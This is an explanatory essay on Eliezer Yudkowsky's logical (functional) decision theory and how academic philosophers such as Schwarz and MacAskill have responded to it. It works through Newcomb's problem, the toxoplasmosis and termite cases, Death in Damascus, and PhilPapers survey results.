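# Yudkowsky's case for logical decision theory and the academic response

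## What do Yudkowsky and academic decision theorists disagree about?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. The main theories score each available act by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and recommend the act with the highest score. They differ over which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT), the view most specialists lean towards, counts only an act's causal effects. Around 2016–17, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a different family of theories, which he calls logical decision theory (LDT). An LDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its own decision algorithm, the whole procedure that turns what it knows and wants into a choice. It therefore treats anything else that depends on that output, such as someone's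 forecast of it, as depending on its choice too. Yudkowsky works outside academic philosophy, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have both published objections to the theory.

Yudkowsky's first example is an election in which Kang gets 50,220 votes and Kodos gets 50,833. With one more vote for Kang, Kodos still wins. A follower of CDT evaluates a vote by holding fixed everything that happened before it and recomputing only what physically follows, so the other ballots stay the same. Yudkowsky notes that an economist who calls voting irrational on these grounds is relying on CDT. He also points to an odd result of this method. If Kang wins by 8,001 to 8,000, each of the 8,001 voters can claim to have single-handedly swung the election, but if Kang wins by 8,003 to 8,000, nobody's vote made any difference.

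Now suppose that 900 other people are reasoning in much the same way about whether to vote. An agent following LDT imagines all 901 decisions changing together, rather than its own changing while the others stay fixed. If all 901 people prefer Kang and would otherwise stay at home, their votes more than cover the gap of 613. But nobody knows how many real voters reason alike enough for this to work. Voting can also be worthwhile under CDT, since even a tiny chance of deciding an election can be worth an hour's trouble to someone who cares what happens to millions of people.

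Yudkowsky calls cases like this Newcomblike problems. In each, an agent's decision correlates with something outside the agent that the act does not physically cause, usually because other people reason similarly or somebody is trying to predict the decision.

### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from a thought experiment that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. In Yudkowsky's telling, an alien called Omega sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. You may take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Omega has already predicted your choice and flown away. It put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. Nobody has ever known Omega to be wrong, and Yudkowsky suggests imagining that it predicted correctly in all 73 earlier runs.

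| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer than people who take two. The argument for taking two boxes is that Omega has already left, so nothing you do now can change whether box B is full or empty. In either column of the table, the bottom row is $1,000 better, so leaving box A behind forfeits that money.

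The arithmetic in both arguments is correct. They differ in how they use the prediction, and the formulas of the two established theories make this difference precise.

### Two ways of scoring an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. Write U(o) for the utility of an outcome o, a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act a is then

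E[U | a] = Σ U(o) · P(o | a)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes and P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given a. This is how probable the agent would find the outcome on being told that it had done a.

Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time and let dollars stand in for utility. Given that you take one box, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. Given that you take both, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

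CDT keeps the shape of the formula and changes the probability:

E[U | a] = Σ U(o) · P(a □→ o)

The box-arrow stands for a counterfactual, so P(a □→ o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent were to do a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that the probability of an outcome depends on the act, and that CDT takes this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. In Newcomb's problem, neither act causally affects box B. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing scores $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing scores $1,000 more whatever q is.

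A pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, long a standard example among philosophers, shows that the two probabilities can differ. The first, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did," is nearly certain, since Kennedy was shot. The second, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have," is a much bolder claim, and anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone will reject it. To assess the first, one treats Oswald's innocence as new information and combines it with everything else known about the day. To assess the second, one imagines the world just as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes that decision but nothing earlier, and works out what would have happened next. EDT uses the probability for the first sentence, and CDT uses the probability for the second. Judea Pearl's theory of causal models supplies precise rules for the imagined change, so this part of CDT need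 not rest on intuition.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same distinction in terms of decision tables. A table like the one above is legitimate only if its columns are independent of the acts. Causal decision theorists require only causal independence, and Omega's past prediction is causally independent of the act. Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, but the prediction is strongly correlated with the act, so for them comparing the acts column by column doesn't show which is better.

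### The cat and the parasite

EDT looks less attractive when an action is evidence of something bad that the agent cannot change. Suppose that toxoplasmosis, an infection people catch from cats, makes them fonder of cats. A vet has confirmed that the cute cat in front of you is free of the parasite, but if you pet it, an observer would conclude that you are 10% more likely to have the infection already. An agent following EDT does not pet the cat, because a 10% higher chance of a nasty disease outweighs the pleasure of petting it. An agent following CDT pets the cat, because doing so has no effect on whether the agent is infected.

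Philosophers more often tell this story as the smoking lesion, in which a gene causes both the urge to smoke and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Yudkowsky switched to cats because he thought the smoking version was more likely to confuse readers. He admits that the parasite may not really affect how people feel about cats, but the example does not depend on this. The usual diagnosis is that an agent who leaves the cat alone is "managing the news", which means avoiding learning something unpleasant without making it any less true. Defenders of EDT deny that their theory has this result. They argue that an agent who has already noticed its urge to pet the cat learns nothing more about its health by petting it.

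Some philosophers wanted to win the million in Newcomb's problem and still pet the cat in the toxoplasmosis problem, so they tried to combine evidential and causal decision theory. Nozick suggested averaging each action's evidential and causal scores, so that an evidential gain of a million dollars could outweigh a causal loss of a thousand.

Yudkowsky reaches the same two answers differently. He accepts the charge that EDT amounts to managing the news, and he keeps CDT's idea that choosing means comparing counterfactuals. But while a CDT agent imagines changing only its present physical act, an LDT agent imagines changing its algorithm's output, wherever that output has effects. Omega predicted your choice by working out what your algorithm would output, so a different output would have meant a different prediction, and LDT favours taking one box. The parasite infected you independently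 of your algorithm, so a different output would not change the infection, and LDT favours petting the cat. Yudkowsky reports that most researchers in this area think of their conditionals as "logical counterfactuals", and some describe LDT as "a causal decision theory about logical facts".

Yudkowsky and his opponents disagree about which supposition a rational agent should make when it asks "what if I did this?" Their dispute does not repeat the one between EDT and CDT, and it is not about whether choices can affect the past. Yudkowsky does not believe that taking one box physically fills it. His opponents accept that one-boxers end up richer, but usually reply that Omega has simply arranged to reward irrationality.

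Wolfgang Schwarz questions this point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Functional decision theory (FDT) is the version of LDT that Yudkowsky published with his colleague Nate Soares, and its formula replaces CDT's supposition about the act with one about the algorithm's output. Schwarz finds two different proposals in their paper. In some passages, Yudkowsky and Soares appear to ask what would happen if the agent took one box, and to answer that the agent would get a million. If that is the theory, Schwarz argues, it is a special case of CDT as several of CDT's founders conceived it, combined with a surprising claim about ordinary English conditionals. The claim is surprising because the natural answer to "What would you get if you took only this empty box?" is "an empty box." In other passages, they ask what would happen if FDT itself recommended one-boxing, and Schwarz thinks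 the whole proposal should be put that way. This seems the better reading, because it fits Yudkowsky's own slogan about the output of the algorithm and avoids an argument about English grammar that he doesn't need to win.

### Is two-boxing the consensus?

Yudkowsky describes CDT as the most commonly accepted decision theory in contemporary philosophy and speaks of a "majority view". Surveys of philosophers support a weaker claim, that more of them favour two-boxing than one-boxing. In the 2020 survey, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% favoured one, and the rest gave some other answer. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough, and if they are included, two-boxers make up less than a quarter of the total. PhilPapers' *Preliminary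 Survey results* for 2009 give 31.4% for two boxes, 21.3% for one and 47.4% for "other" among 931 philosophers. The difference between the years is not good evidence of growth, since the organisers surveyed a broader population in 2020 and handled the answers differently, and they warn against the comparison.

Specialists favor two-boxing by a much wider margin. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks the figures down by field. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one, or about 35 people against 10. One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers in only two fields, aesthetics and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, each represented by fewer than twenty people. The post's author, who sides with one-boxing, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein looked at every poll they could find, and *A survey of polls on Newcomb's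 problem* reports that groups outside philosophy are mostly split more evenly, with a tendency towards one-boxing.

So philosophers as a whole have no consensus, but a clear majority of specialists in the problem favor two-boxing. The survey doesn't show whether studying the problem turns people into two-boxers or two-boxers are drawn to studying it. It is also a poor guide to the standing of LDT, because it asked about Newcomb's problem, and a philosopher can one-box without accepting Yudkowsky's theory, as many did long before him. *The philosopher's paradox* lists academic defenders of one-boxing going back to Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit in 1972, among them Terence Horgan, Huw Price and Wolfgang Spohn, and adds Arif Ahmed as a critic of CDT.

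### The essay and the papers around it

The essay is an unfinished draft. Yudkowsky warns at the top that it is missing many links and some diagrams, and he leaves parts of the argument to longer articles. He wrote it for Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Arbital's overview page, *Logical decision theories*, lists it beside companion introductions for economists and computer scientists. The material later moved to the discussion forum LessWrong. According to a note there on the landing page of Arbital's guide to the subject, the guide was a work in progress and "didn't lead anywhere".

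LDT builds on two earlier theories from the same circle. Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, adds nodes to the agent's causal model for logical facts such as the output of an algorithm. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, the agent follows the policy that was best before it observed anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

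Academic philosophers had independently come close to some of this. David Gauthier argued in 1986 that if it is rational to adopt a disposition to cooperate, it is rational to act on it. Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act at the outset. Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. Justin Fisher, in an unpublished manuscript, judged acts by the dispositions behind them. So the idea of assessing something larger than the single act was not new. Yudkowsky's more distinctive step is to tie the choice to a computation, so that it also covers a predictor or a stranger who runs the same computation.

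Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) presented the programme to academic readers in *Functional Decision Theory*, which they revised in May 2018. Schwarz, a decision theorist, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended allowing a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round and the editors rejected it. He took the unusual step of publishing the reasons for his recommendation. He separates his disagreement with the paper from his verdict as a referee ("I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers"). In his account, a publishable paper makes a significant point, is clearly written, places itself correctly in the existing literature and supports its claims with coherent arguments, and he thought this one did only the first. He complains, among other things, that it explains too little about the central supposition and repeatedly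 claims that FDT "outperforms" CDT, when that depends on how one measures performance.

The rejection applied to one manuscript and did not keep the theory out of the journals. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, among the most selective in the discipline, published "Cheating Death in Damascus", in which Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein argue for FDT over both older theories. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had posted a critique on LessWrong in September 2019. He argued that FDT gives unacceptable advice in some cases and that there is often no fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical system is running. The argument resumed in June and July 2026.

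## How does logical decision theory reach its answers, and is the method fully defined?

To follow Yudkowsky's rule, "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm," an agent needs some way of working out what would follow from one output or another. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a formula for this, which they obtain by altering a standard formula for CDT:

CDT: choose the a with the highest E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

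FDT: choose the a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is utility, P is the agent's probabilities, x is what the agent has observed (OBS), and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The instruction do(…) comes from Pearl's theory of causal models. To carry it out, the agent sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

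An agent following CDT sets the variable ACT, which represents what its body does, while an agent following FDT sets a variable that represents what its decision function outputs when given P, G and x. The FDT agent's model therefore has to contain a variable for the output of the same calculation that uses the model, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent only needs to name the output, not know it in advance, and that a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

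### Two calculators

The graph for FDT needs arrows that a causal graph leaves out. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. The behaviour of both machines depends on the function they both compute, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein say the results are identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

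Causal dependence counts as a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note also depends on the sum. Coincidence does not count. Suppose the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. The Tokyo one would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

A predictor who has built an accurate model of you resembles the second calculator, so in an FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision function to both the act and the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the prediction matches whichever output the agent imagines 99% of the time. FDT therefore gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two (the paper prints $999,000 for EDT's one-boxing, but its own probabilities give $990,000). In a CDT agent's graph, no arrow links the act to the prediction, so two-boxing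 stays $1,000 better.

FDT disagrees with EDT when the correlation comes from something other than the agent's decision function. In the smoking lesion case, no arrow runs from the function to the cancer, so an FDT agent smokes.

An FDT agent can work out that it will take one box, and so become almost certain that box B is full. It still doesn't take both, because it evaluates two-boxing by imagining that its function gives the other output, not by adding that act to what it now believes. In that imagined world, the predictor probably foresaw two-boxing and left box B empty.

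### A hitchhiker and a letter about termites

In Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT. You are dying in the desert, and a selfish driver offers to take you to town if you promise to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. You value your life at $1,000,000 and place no value on keeping a promise for its own sake. Once in town, a CDT agent refuses to pay because it has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows that it is safe, and learning that it had paid would tell it only that it had lost $1,000. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

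Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares work through it with numbers. You can now see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see that both are full. Agents following CDT or EDT compare $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, and they take both.

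An FDT agent does not make that comparison, because the two formulas also treat observations differently. The CDT formula includes OBS = x, so a CDT agent takes what it sees as settled before it weighs its options. An FDT agent uses x only to select which output to vary, in this case its output on seeing a full box. The predictor foresees that output with probability 0.99. Write q for the chance that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. The expected values are then:

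One-box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10 × q

Two-box on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 × q

One-boxing beats two-boxing by at least $979,010 for any value of q. The agent can see the million dollars in the box, but its calculation still includes worlds in which the box is empty.

The termites letter is a problem for EDT. An honest and reliable predictor finds out whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000, and writes to ask for $1,000. She explains that she sent the letter if and only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if it pays, its house has no termites, and if it refuses, its house has them. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

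An FDT agent refuses because being disposed to pay loses more money on average. Let t be the chance of termites before any letter arrives, and suppose the predictor is never wrong. An agent disposed to refuse loses $1,000,000 × t on average. An agent disposed to pay loses the same amount to termites, plus $1,000 whenever the house is sound, because that is when it gets the letter. Being disposed to pay therefore costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − t) on average. A CDT agent also refuses, for the simpler reason that paying has no effect on the termites.

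In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) devised an earlier version in which a researcher demands $100 million from a share-trading AI that estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal costing it $150 million. Such cases are harder for defenders of EDT to answer than the cat or smoker cases. An EDT agent pays even if it knows its own motives perfectly, so its defenders cannot appeal to self-knowledge.

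### Choosing outputs or whole policies

The formula in Yudkowsky's essay has a different shape:

Q(s) = the action that π assigns to s, where π is the policy with the highest Σ U(o) · P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o)

Q is the agent's algorithm and s is its sense data. The last term is the probability of outcome o, supposing that the algorithm outputs the policy π as a matter of logic. The agent picks a whole policy, then looks up the action for what it has observed. By contrast, an agent using the paper's formula varies only the output for its actual observation and takes its other outputs as given, which is why q had to appear in the sums above.

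In an invented example, two copies of an agent sit in rooms marked 1 and 2, and both win a prize if one presses the left button and the other presses the right. If the copy in room 1 chooses only its output for room 1, it has to guess the output for room 2. If it thinks left and right are equally likely there, it has no reason to prefer either button. An agent that instead chooses a policy covering both rooms can select "left in room 1, right in room 2" and win.

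Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the version with policies, and that the choice affects some problems with several agents but none in their paper. Soares and Fallenstein argue for policies on general grounds. An agent that chooses policies can always pick one that responds to observations in the ordinary way, but an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always act as the best policy requires.

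### What else would be different?

In all these calculations, somebody has already specified what depends on the agent's output, but nobody has a general method for working this out. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would convert the agent's probabilities into those for a world where a given logical sentence holds. They admit that they do not know how to define this operator, so they require a graph of the dependencies to be supplied instead. They call the foundations of the resulting equation "shakier" than those of CDT, because Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for the non-causal arrows.

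Yudkowsky names two partial methods. One is to add logical facts to an ordinary causal model, but this may not work for anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. The other is to treat "my algorithm outputs this" as a premise and work out what can be proved from it, but this gives strange results in some cases.

FDT relies on counterpossibles, which are suppositions that are logically impossible. If a function outputs "one-box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that there are no good models for supposing impossible things. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that method, if FDT recommended two-boxing instead of one-boxing, box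 B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would still be probabilities. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while it imagines the impossible output, but arithmetic entails that the output is something else. The rules of probability forbid being certain of premises while rejecting what they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT satisfies a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic conditions on preference and belief, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. Schwarz also asks whether the agent, when it imagines FDT giving a different output in one problem, should hold FDT's outputs in other problems fixed. If not, the theory might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another situation.

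The graph does prevent everything from following from a falsehood, because an agent using it derives nothing from the falsehood. The agent changes one variable and recomputes only the variables that the arrows lead to from there. But the results then depend entirely on the arrows, and FDT has no account of where they come from.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical" because people already manage this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians reasoned comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, without knowing whether it was true, and ordinary people notice when others are predicting them and take this into account. These examples are a good reason to expect workable rules of thumb. They are weaker evidence that counterpossibles have definite answers, because the mathematicians did not know whether their supposition was impossible,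 whereas an FDT agent may be nearly certain what its function outputs and must still suppose the opposite.

Technical work has the same gap. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents a method for assigning probabilities to logical claims. In the limit, the method assigns probability zero to Fermat's last theorem being false, and it does not guarantee reasonable probabilities conditional on the theorem being false.

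Schwarz wonders why the agent should not suppose something merely false, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box." This seems to work when a predictor has examined the agent, since a different disposition would have led her to a different prediction. It helps less with a stranger across the universe who happens to run the same procedure, because the stranger would be the same even if the agent were different. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, that the agent should imagine using a different decision function, because it would still have to imagine that everyone predicting its actual function had predicted something else.

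### Which predictors count?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines that Scots tend to take one box, English people tend to take two, and the predictor knows only your nationality. She can predict your choice better than chance without running or modelling anything like your algorithm. FDT would then seem to treat the match between your choice and her forecast as mere correlation, and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that the appeal of one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works.

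Accepting two-boxing in such cases may be less embarrassing than he suggests. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that it is rational to take both boxes when the predictor uses present-day technology to exploit statistical patterns. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation, so you should take one box. Neal recommends one-boxing and two-boxing in roughly the same cases as FDT, but he does so in defence of CDT. If he is right, Newcomb's problem gives no reason to replace CDT.

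MacAskill also argues that any such line will be arbitrary. If a physical condition, like the lesion, makes people more likely to one-box and also puts money in box B by a blind mechanism, FDT recommends two-boxing. If an agent instead inspects the condition, predicts your choice from it and puts the money in herself, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. Agents who barely understand what they are doing fall between these two cases, and somewhere in that range a tiny change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

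EDT's advice also reverses when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so a reversal alone is no objection. But at that point the two options are almost equally good. With a 99% accurate predictor, the advantage in MacAskill's sequence would jump from $1,000 for two-boxing to $979,000 for one-boxing. An agent that is unsure whether the prediction depends on its algorithm can avoid the jump by weighing both possibilities. It should take one box if it thinks the chance of dependence is more than 1 in 980.

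This works only if there is a fact to be unsure about, and MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether a predictor has run your algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the foreign minus sign means what ours does, but the same function in a different notation if it means "positive". He argues that nothing in the machines themselves determines which reading is right. Most accounts of computation also allow one physical process to run very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match your algorithm, you would have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice.

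*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, concedes that FDT as stated is underdefined and proposes a version without counterpossibles. A "pragmatic" agent starts from CDT's recommendation, then looks for processes that match its own decision process once their inputs and outputs are relabelled. It tests each candidate by ordinary means, such as comparing code or running randomised trials, and weights it by the probability that the match is real. It departs from CDT only when it finds a match it can benefit from. The two calculators match once their signs are swapped, so nobody has to decide what the foreign minus sign means. Nobody has proposed a usable match between a brain and the US economy. A predictor who goes by nationality offers no match either, so the agent takes both boxes, and a Scot who keeps taking one is making a mistake.

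This proposal gives definite advice in more cases, but it makes the right choice depend on which matches an agent can find. The agent also still has to assume that a different choice would go with a different result in the matching process, which is part of what the critics dispute.

### Does CDT have the same problem?

In a comment under MacAskill's critique, the researcher Abram Demski argued that updateless decision theory avoids much of the trouble. It clearly defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before its observation. In a game with one player and fully stated rules, applying this standard requires no impossible mathematics, because the rules already determine what each policy leads to. The arithmetic for the termites letter is an example. Demski added that FDT's vagueness was partly deliberate,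 as he understood the name to be an umbrella term. He granted that his reply does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that updateless theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

Defenders of LDT make the same complaint about CDT. Yudkowsky remarks that many discussions of CDT treat causal counterfactuals as self-evident, and that FDT is no less formal than CDT presented that way. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified because it requires a graph in which the agent's action is a single variable, while the action really arises from many transistors or neurons and the agent may be running on several machines. When the argument resumed in 2026, one defender added that Pearl's definitions of causality are ultimately circular, so causal graphs also lack a full foundation.

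An experimenter can often test a causal arrow by changing one thing and watching another, but nobody can test a logical dependency this way, because nobody can change what a function outputs for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares describe inferring logical dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

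## Do the essay's arguments against causal decision theory succeed?

Yudkowsky admits that LDT is unfinished but thinks it already has a better claim than CDT to be the principle of rational choice. He argues that CDT's counterfactuals have no special authority, that in fair problems agents who ignore them end up richer, and that a CDT agent would pay to stop following CDT.

### Do CDT's counterfactuals have special authority?

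Critics often object that one-boxers act as if their choice could fill the box, when it can't. Yudkowsky replies that there are no alternative worlds anyone could inspect to see what would have happened. Asking "what if I took both boxes?" means imagining an outcome according to a rule, and CDT and LDT use different rules. A critic who calls LDT's answers false because they differ from CDT's is therefore assuming the point in dispute. He adds that LDT's rule is less strange in one way. If you must imagine that 91 is prime, you should at least imagine it being prime every time. Similarly, if you imagine your algorithm giving a different output, you should imagine it doing so everywhere it runs.

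Some academic philosophers also doubt that causation deserves its special role. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, Spencer describes Huw Price and Yang Liu's argument that CDT faces a dilemma. If causation depends on the agent's point of view, an agent who takes one box can count as causing the million to be there, and CDT recommends one-boxing. If causation is objective, it is mysterious why it should determine what is rational. Spencer suggests that a rational agent maximises its expectation of the value its choice would actually yield, and that what a choice would yield is a causal matter. He grants that this last step needs a defence.

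So far, this only puts the two rules on an equal footing. Yudkowsky then turns to the one supposition that anyone can check against reality, the one about the act the agent actually performs. Suppose that two-thirds of people take one box, and that a CDT agent who doesn't yet know its own choice uses this figure as its probability that box B is full. It calculates that taking both boxes is worth about $667,667. It takes both and gets $1,000, because Omega predicted that it would.

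In the ordinary problem this error doesn't affect the choice, because two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing at any probability. Yudkowsky therefore adds a tax that takes half the winnings unless the agent pays a $900 fee. The agent presses one of four buttons.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Value to a CDT agent that thinks box B is 2/3 likely to be full |
|---|---|---|---|
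| Both boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 | $333,833 |
| Only box B, no fee | $500,000 | $0 | $333,333 |
| Both boxes, pay fee | $1,000,100 | $100 | $666,767 |
| Only box B, pay fee | $999,100 | −$900 | $665,767 |

The agent takes both boxes and pays the fee, even though it knows that people who press this button tend to end up with $100. Omega predicted that the agent would take both boxes, so the agent keeps $100. It could have kept $500 by taking both boxes without paying the fee.

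But the example works only if the agent keeps using the two-thirds figure after realising it will take both boxes. If it revises the figure, it will stop paying the fee once it thinks the chance of a full box is below 1 in 1,250. A causal theorist can therefore reject the premise that a CDT agent ignores evidence about its own choice. Doing so doesn't change what CDT recommends here, since two-boxing looks better whatever the agent expects to do.

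### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory (CDT) does worse in problems where predicting your own choice gives you a reason to change it. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's Death in Damascus, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die if you and Death are in the same city. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting yours, and his predictions are never wrong. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sets the value of your life at $1,000 and the cost of fleeing at $1. If you expect to stay, you expect Death to be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but once you expect to flee, staying looks better. A CDT agent that keeps updating on its latest inclination can switch between the two forever.

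Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed that the agent should adjust its expectations gradually until it reaches an equilibrium. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that it will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so it becomes more confident that it will flee, which makes staying more attractive. It settles at 50.05% confident that it will stay, where both options look equally good. Joyce says either option is then permissible, while Arntzenius thinks CDT tells the agent only what to believe.

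Yudkowsky objects that the agent still misjudges its prospects. It chooses as though it had about an even chance of surviving, so it would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if it survives, although it is certain to die. Arif Ahmed devised a case that is worse for CDT, which Levinstein and Soares take up. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the agent can buy a coin whose toss Death cannot predict. Letting the coin choose the city gives the agent a 50% chance of living. But whatever a CDT agent believes about Death's location, it values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, and it values buying the coin at $499, so it declines the coin and dies.

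Levinstein and Soares concede that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they construct a case in which every standard version does worse than FDT. In Death on Olympus, you can go to either city for free, or you can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth $1,000 to you, and dying in a city is worth nothing. If you die on Olympus, you get a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, for a net gain of $500. If you survive there, you are $1 down. Wherever Death has gone, either city beats Olympus by at least $1. A CDT agent therefore goes to a city and dies with nothing, while an FDT agent climbs the mountain and gains $500.

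An EDT agent also buys the coin and climbs the mountain, so these cases count against CDT without favouring LDT over EDT. Levinstein and Soares use the termites letter to rule out EDT. A philosopher can also give up part of CDT and still two-box. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle that the usual argument for two-boxing relies on. They instead defend two-boxing with a principle that links rational choice to maximising actual value.

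Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT goes wrong because the agent imagines its body doing one thing while its decision function outputs another, which is impossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. When he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines your decision function outputting one-boxing as well. The prediction would then be wrong, which is possible if the predictor is fallible. He says he knows of no case, including Ahmed's coin, in which CDT, "properly spelled out", gives a problematic verdict.

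This answers the charge of impossibility for fallible predictors. If Death never errs, a CDT agent still has to imagine him erring. A causal theorist can defend this by rejecting the premise that an agent's suppositions should match what it expects to happen. But the theorist must then call it rational to refuse to pay a dollar for a 50% chance of life when you are sure you will otherwise die. These seem to me the most damaging cases against CDT, though they leave open what should replace it.

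### If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?

Joyce answered this question in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel took the extra $1,000 and got nothing more, while Irene refused it and got the million. Rachel explains that the psychologist who made the predictions expected her to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. When Irene asks, Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but says she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

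Yudkowsky thinks this wrongly implies that Omega is prejudiced against rational agents. He contrasts Omega with two other aliens. Omicron hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Upsilon fills box B only for agents who take one box because "one-boxing" comes before "two-boxing" alphabetically. Both single out a particular algorithm, so the results don't measure how well anyone decides. Omega fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if the results depend only on how the agent behaves or would behave. He adds that Rachel remains a two-boxer only because she treats her type as fixed, when her own reasoning determines it.

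Rachel can reply that her reasoning today causes her act but did not cause the psychologist's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a deterministic world a CDT agent could not have acted differently either, so "control" is as puzzling for acts as for algorithms. This is a good response to the objection that an algorithm's output is already fixed, but it doesn't address Rachel's reply, which is about what her reasoning causes.

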